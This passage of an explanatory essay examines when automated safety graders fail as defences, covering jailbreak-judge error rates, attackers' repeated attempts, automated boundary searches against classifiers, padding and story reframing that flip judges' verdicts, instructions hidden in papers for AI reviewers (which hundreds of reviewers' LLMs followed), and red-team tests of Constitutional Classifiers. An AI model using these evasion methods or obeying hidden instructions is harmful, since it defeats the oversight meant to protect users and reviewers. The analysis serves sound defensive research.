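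These errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One of the five attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps a reply that a judge flags as harmful, so it selects for the judge's mistakes even though it wasn't designed to fool the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, and its errors were independent, such an attack would appear to succeed on 63% of requests without ever getting a harmful answer. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after correction for false flags.

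The coin-flip figure applies to replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, not to safety judging in general. People labelled only those replies and found just 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The sample therefore contains few of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The labellers also counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge with a stricter definition would be marked wrong on such replies. But flagged replies determine a reported success rate, so the study tests the judges where their errors matter most.

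The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one flagged reply to 71% with five. Real errors cluster on particular requests, so the chance with five is lower than 71%. The researchers also selected the 41 kinds of request that the judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%, but a test limited to those leaves out the harms that are hardest to recognise.

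Correcting the success rates properly requires human labels for every combination of attack and model. At 200 labels per combination, five attacks on four models would need 4,000 labels.

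## When does an automated grader fail as a defence?

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often attacks succeed. Companies also use similar judges to stop attacks, by blocking any chatbot reply that the judge flags. Attackers choose what to send the judge, so its average accuracy matters less than the worst mistake they can find with the resources they have.

### Repeated attempts

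Suppose a gate has a false acceptance rate *a* and an attacker makes *n* independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If a grader misses 2% of attacks, a single attempt almost always fails, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the miss rate to 0.02% lowers that chance to 2%, but it rises back to 86% if the attacker can make 10,000 attempts.

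Attempts are often not independent. If a gate always gives the same verdict on the same text, resubmitting that text achieves nothing. Some goals may also be harder than others. Suppose the 2% is an average of 4% for half of the attacker's possible goals and zero for the rest. An attacker with a randomly chosen goal then has a 49% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but an attacker who knows which goals are easier and picks one of them has a 98% chance. Attackers who learn from each refusal also do better than the formula predicts.

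Other attackers need many successes, which helps the defender. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) modelled someone who needs a chatbot's help with every step of a long scientific process, such as making a weapon. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, so the attacker would get detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time. But an attacker who can ask again, and can tell a good answer from a bad one, will do much better.

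Rate limits, identity checks and penalties leave *a* unchanged but make attempts slower or more expensive. When *a* is 2%, the first success takes 50 attempts on average, so a limit of ten attempts per day makes the attack take about five days. If the operator closes an account after five blocked attempts, each account has a 9.6% chance of success and the attacker needs about ten accounts. An identity check can make that many accounts hard to get.

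Penalties work differently. Let *V* be the value of a success, *L* the cost of getting caught, and *d* the share of failed attempts that the defender detects. An attempt is worth making only if

*aV* > (1 − *a*)*dL*

To justify an attempt, a success has to be worth more than 49 times the penalty if the defender detects every failure, but five times is enough if the defender detects only a tenth of them.

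### What practice costs

When a grader is cheap to run, an attacker can afford to test many versions of an output against it. A thousand verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the small judges priced earlier, cost $0.37. A thousand expert reviews of a research proposal would cost $54,900, and the experts would notice someone resubmitting the same proposal with small changes. An attacker who can query the defender's grader directly may pay nothing, because the defender pays for every verdict.

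*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested such practice against two of the best-defended chatbots with an automated search, using only whether the gate had blocked each request. The search got past Anthropic's classifiers after about 660,000 queries, for $330, and past the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 after about 800,000, for $210. The attacks it found also worked on harmful questions that the search had not used.

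Those prices exclude months of research. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. If the filter had blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the operator had closed each account after 100 blocks, the attack would have needed 3,300 accounts. AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, and doubts that classifying single requests better would be enough. Both companies have since added defences against this attack.

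### Safety judges under attack

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four safety judges on 596 chatbot replies that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. One judge was a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark, and the other three were small general models with a grading prompt. Gao then added harmless-sounding text around the harmful replies that each judge had caught, without changing the harmful part. The last column shows how many of these replies the judge then labelled harmless in at least one altered version. The error rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Gao reports.

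| Judge | Harmful replies accepted | Harmless replies rejected | Caught replies accepted after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 16% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 13% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 1% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 1% | 100% |

The classifier flagged too many harmless replies but missed few harmful ones. The two Qwen models missed so many that they would be useless for blocking harmful replies even without an attack. Adding a single sentence reversed 39% to 88% of the three general models' correct verdicts.

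The classifier did much worse when the attack used its weights, which anyone can download. A short automated search reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts, or 70%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 86%. A longer search would probably reverse more. Two people checked 80 of the replies whose verdicts had changed. They disagreed on five at first, but after settling these they found that all 80 were still harmful. In two of the five, the added text had also misled one of the people.

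Gao's general models were small and their prompts untuned, so these results are weak evidence about the best current judges. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges, including GPT-4o-mini, in *Style Over Substance* and found that such changes barely affected most of them. But one change of framing got 12.3% of harmful replies past Llama Guard 4, a filter already in use. The same change did not affect another filter, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

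The reversed verdicts stayed reversed when Zhou and colleagues repeated the test, so sending a blocked reply again would gain an attacker little. Trying the same framing on 20 different replies would get at least one through 93% of the time, if outcomes were independent. With GPT-4o-mini, a prompt that told the judge to ignore tone made the attack about a tenth as effective. This fix may not work more widely, because warnings in the prompt did nothing against the attacks in RobustJudge, many of which didn't rely on tone.

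A judge that resists one surface change may not resist another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the same HarmBench classifier and three other judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. Rewriting the replies as stories hardly changed people's labels, but the classifier's false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 36%. Adding a long harmless passage instead raised the rate from 12% to 24%, and a much longer one raised it to 94%. Gao's additions were at most five sentences long, which may be why the classifier looked so robust.

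WildGuard was the most accurate of the four graders on unaltered replies, at 93%, so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked it. But it accepted every harmful reply after Eiras and colleagues added harmless text. Larger models were not consistently more robust in tests of 11 judges by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who found that apologetic wording alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

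### Instructions hidden in submitted papers

Peer review decides which research gets published, and AI now does some of the reviewing. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that the AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In their own experiments, they found AI reviews better than strong human ones on every measure they could construct. But they tested ordinary papers, and an AI that reviews those well can still fail to stop papers written to manipulate it.

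Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, in text that people can't easily see. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv in July 2025, and none among published papers. The true number was probably higher, because the search looked for known phrases and authors could delete the text after review. The study rejects the defence that the instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests, and a trap would not need to ask for a good review.

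More cases have turned up since. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports a hidden prompt in a now-retracted paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. It also reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a hidden instruction in a figure in a preprint. The journal version did not contain the instruction. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff had hidden similar instructions in court filings. Nobody reliably knows how common the practice is.

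Conferences have responded mainly with penalties. In 2025 the machine-learning conference ICML declared that hiding instructions to get a favourable review was misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use LLMs. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML compared this to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. For 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection, which ICML can punish with "cascading desk rejections" that extend to an author's other submissions.

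ICML also hid its own instructions in every submission in 2026, to catch reviewers who gave papers to an LLM against the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers with papers of their own at stake broke the rules. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, said in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. A critic in the same article, Atito, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Hundreds of reviewers' LLMs followed the conference's hidden instructions, so they might also have followed instructions hidden by an author.

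Penalties deter only manipulation that someone can detect. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) raised AI reviewers' scores by rewording a paper's abstract, without hidden text or any change to the science. The best version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The attack took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and the attacker didn't need to know which model would review it.

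Such rewording is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, so *d* is close to zero and even a severe penalty has little effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, describes a similar shift from hidden commands to subtler rewriting. It also reports that some AI reviewers resist hidden instructions much better than others, so conferences that use AI reviews should test several models before choosing one.

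### Layered classifiers

The best evidence that an automated grader can work as a defence comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are models trained to block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training examples come from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. Testers tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to a set of forbidden questions.

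Sharma and colleagues describe a test in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to win up to $15,000. None got a prototype to answer all ten questions, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a week-long public test in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. The defence held for five days, but in the last two, four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The testers had an advantage over real attackers because an automated grader scored their results, while a real attacker would have to try out the chatbot's instructions to find out whether they worked.

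*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with two layers. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, screens every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier that reads the request and reply together, and the two scores together decide the outcome. The table compares this system with earlier designs. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

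| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final design adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the chatbot. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that design without finding a universal jailbreak.

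The newer grader is clearly much cheaper, but it may not be more secure. At the first generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The lower cost is still valuable, because the results show no sign of weaker protection.

Paid testing can also miss attacks that other people find. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and AISI's automated attack shows why outside tests matter.

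Whether a grader has failed as a defence also depends on what it was meant to stop. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a jailbreak. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Aiming to stop only universal jailbreaks makes sense when an attacker needs help with many steps, but not when one answer is enough to do harm.

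### What makes a gate hold

An automated grader is hardest to fool when faking a good output takes as much work as producing one. Proof checkers come closest to this. Most research can't be formalised for a proof checker, but a journal can rerun a paper's code on the original data, and rewording the abstract won't change the result. An author could still fabricate the data, but that takes more work than editing a paragraph and leaves evidence that investigators could find.

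Adding a second grader helps if it has different weaknesses. If an output has to pass two graders, each with a 2% false acceptance rate and independent errors, 0.04% of bad outputs pass both. An attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts then falls from 87% to 4%. If both graders accept the same bad outputs, the chance stays at 87%. Anthropic's probe and classifier made less similar errors than two ordinary classifiers did, and together they blocked more attacks. The probe uses internal activations while the classifier uses text, so a disguise that gets past one may not get past the other.

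A second gate causes extra rejections. Anthropic limited these by having the probe escalate suspicious conversations instead of refusing them, much like the cascades used for measurement.

Human review of a random sample can reveal an attack that an automated grader keeps accepting. If people check a share *s* of accepted outputs and recognise every bad one, an attack used *m* times goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *s*)ᵐ. With 1% of outputs checked, an attack used 100 times goes unnoticed 37% of the time, and one used 300 times only 5% of the time. The sample has to be random, because attackers can learn to avoid whatever triggers a check. Sampling works well against spam or inflated reviews, where each success does little harm, but it offers little protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

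Defenders also need to test the grader with adaptive attackers who know how it works, can use automated search, and can attack the software around it. In Sharma's test, one apparent universal jailbreak was a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The most successful testers mostly exploited the LLM that scored their results, for example by producing very long replies that scored points by their length. Some of the reported successes were therefore failures of the test's grader, not of the classifiers.
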